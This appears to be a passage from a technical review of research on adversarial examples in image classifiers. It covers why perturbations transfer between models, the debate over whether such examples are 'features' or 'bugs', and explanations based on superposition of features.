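Two accurate models can both be easy to fool without being fooled by the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues showed this using images of the digits 3 and 7. On the original images, perturbations transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. To build the counterexample, they altered two central pixels in every image, giving the two pixels opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

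The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute that product but a linear model cannot, so the two models learned different features. Flipping the sign of one of the two pixels reverses the sign of the product, which fools the quadratic model but not the linear one. The usual gradient attack on the linear model does not fool the quadratic one, so an attacker has to combine both perturbations to fool both models.

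The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real datasets behave this way. But it shows that vulnerability alone does not make perturbations transfer between models, which also have to rely on the same features.

### Useful features that break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes an account of what the models share. The argument for two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ is as follows.

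1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$.
2. A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed perturbation of each image, so that $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y f(x+\delta)] > 0$.
3. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.
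4. Image datasets contain many useful features that are not robust, and people do not notice them.
5. Models trained on similar data learn similar features of this kind, so a perturbation that reverses them for one model reverses them for others.

Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, which an attacker can lower by up to 1.5, and another has a correlation of 0.5, which the attacker can lower by up to 0.2. In the worst case, the correlations fall to −0.7 and 0.3. Ordinary training favours the first feature, even though an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label.

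The first two steps are definitions, and the third follows from the training loss. The fourth and fifth are empirical claims, and an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the fourth. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabeled the image with that class. For example, they labeled a picture of a dog "cat" if the network now classified it as a cat. To a person, almost every label in the new training set looks wrong. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

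| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will classify real dogs as cats on the test set. The network in that row still reached 43.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it classify real photographs.

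The result of the random version is harder to interpret, because an attack can also slightly strengthen robust features of the new class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimates that such features account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. With fixed labels, the robust features point to the wrong class, so this leak cannot explain the result.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robustness. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network's features instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

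For the fifth step, they trained five network designs on the fixed-label images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when trained normally. Five designs is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with perturbations carrying features that some designs learn more readily than others.

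### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and almost no other. For a network $f$, a target class $t$ and ten further networks $f_i$ trained from different random starts, the attack minimises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The first term makes $f$ predict $t$, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class. This removes the shared part of the gradient described earlier. The table compares the result with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. The new network in the third column was not among the ten. The last two columns repeat the fixed-label experiment, in which each class takes the label of the next one.

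| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training | Accuracy on shifted labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $l_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, $l_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $l_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, $l_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels and learned almost nothing about the true labels. So an ordinary network has at least two kinds of error close to its inputs, and PGD finds perturbations that contain useful features because it follows the whole gradient.

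Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels. Changes of up to 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability here comes from overfitting.

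In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept both results. They say they claimed only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing a model's bugs will therefore not remove those examples. They also say the first experiment supports their view, because the perturbations that do not transfer are the ones from which a model learns nothing.

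That reply is persuasive about transfer but weaker on Engstrom and colleagues' further claim that networks trained on the fixed-label images learn the fragile features more readily than the visible ones. Nakkiran's PGD results support this claim in $l_2$, where the fragile features led by 33.2% to 27.3%, but not in $l_\infty$, where the visible shapes led by 40.4% to 23.7%. How readily a network learns fragile features rather than visible ones seems to depend on the attack used to make the images.

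### Interference between stored features

The feature account does not explain which perturbation will reverse a given feature, or why. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for an explanation in the network's internal representations. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. If three class directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other, adding one unit along the first lowers each of the other two scores by 0.5. Many small, apparently unrelated changes can therefore add up to a large change in one class's score.

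They first studied small linear networks. The input lists evidence for several classes, the right answer is the class with the most evidence, and the network has to squeeze the list through a narrower hidden layer. Since the rule is known, they could check that a perturbation had not changed the true class. With encoder matrix $W_e$ and class directions $w_i$, the best $l_2$ perturbation from class $y$ to class $t$ is proportional to

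$$W_e^\top (w_t - w_y).$$

PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, which is unsurprising for a linear network. None of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example once the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, which is more informative.

The transfer test compared networks trained from different random starts. The data determined how similarly the networks arranged their class directions, which in turn determined how often attacks transferred. When the evidence for each class was independent, every network had a different arrangement, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When a cyclic pattern linked all the classes, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

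The evidence is thinner for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores, and used the class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the new one. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten, and the two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Class directions interfered in similar ways across training runs, which should help attacks transfer, but the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the toy networks.

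In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units. Increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Vulnerability dipped sharply once, when features settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

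For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. Adversarially trained versions were easier to reconstruct with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into a few features at a time. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. That suggestion goes well beyond their evidence, because they could not directly change the superposition in a real network. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

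The two accounts are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data, while the superposition account attributes it to how the network stores what it has learned. On either account, models trained on similar data end up with similar weaknesses. Dimension-based accounts like that of Salvatore and colleagues explain why errors are close to inputs, but not why two networks fail on the same perturbation.

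### Similar behaviour with different internals

Stevinson and colleagues prove that if one network's hidden directions are a rotated copy of another's, both have the same best perturbation of the input. But a perturbation applied to the hidden layer itself can affect the two networks differently. If the second network's hidden layer is a copy of the first's two-dimensional hidden layer rotated by 90°, the direction $(1,\ 0)$ in the first network corresponds to $(0,\ 1)$ in the second. Adding $(1,\ 0)$ to both hidden layers therefore has different effects, although the two networks give identical answers to every image.

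Gupta and colleagues distinguished in 2025 between attacks on inputs, which transfer, and attacks on internal representations, which mostly do not. The feature-based attacks in the previous section are attacks on inputs, since they use the substitute's internal features to choose a perturbation but apply it to the pixels.

A measure of similarity that ignores rotation might therefore predict transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried centred kernel alignment, which compares the pairs of images that each network treats as alike. A decision tree predicted the success of transferred Carlini–Wagner and query attacks with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. The networks' similarity averaged 0.45 and ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which leaves little variation to learn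 a relationship from. The gradient cosine is probably the better guide when both models are available, because it directly measures the quantity in the first-order formula.

### Perturbations that also affect people

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations designed to transfer between networks also shifted people's answers when they saw the photographs for less than a tenth of a second. Brief viewing makes the task harder, so the result is little evidence of how people would answer if they could study the picture.

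In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues described earlier, people given more time still made some of the same mistakes as a robust network. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, which fits the feature account. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on features that small changes can reverse. The remaining features are closer to the ones people use, so an attack on such a network has to alter something that people also see.
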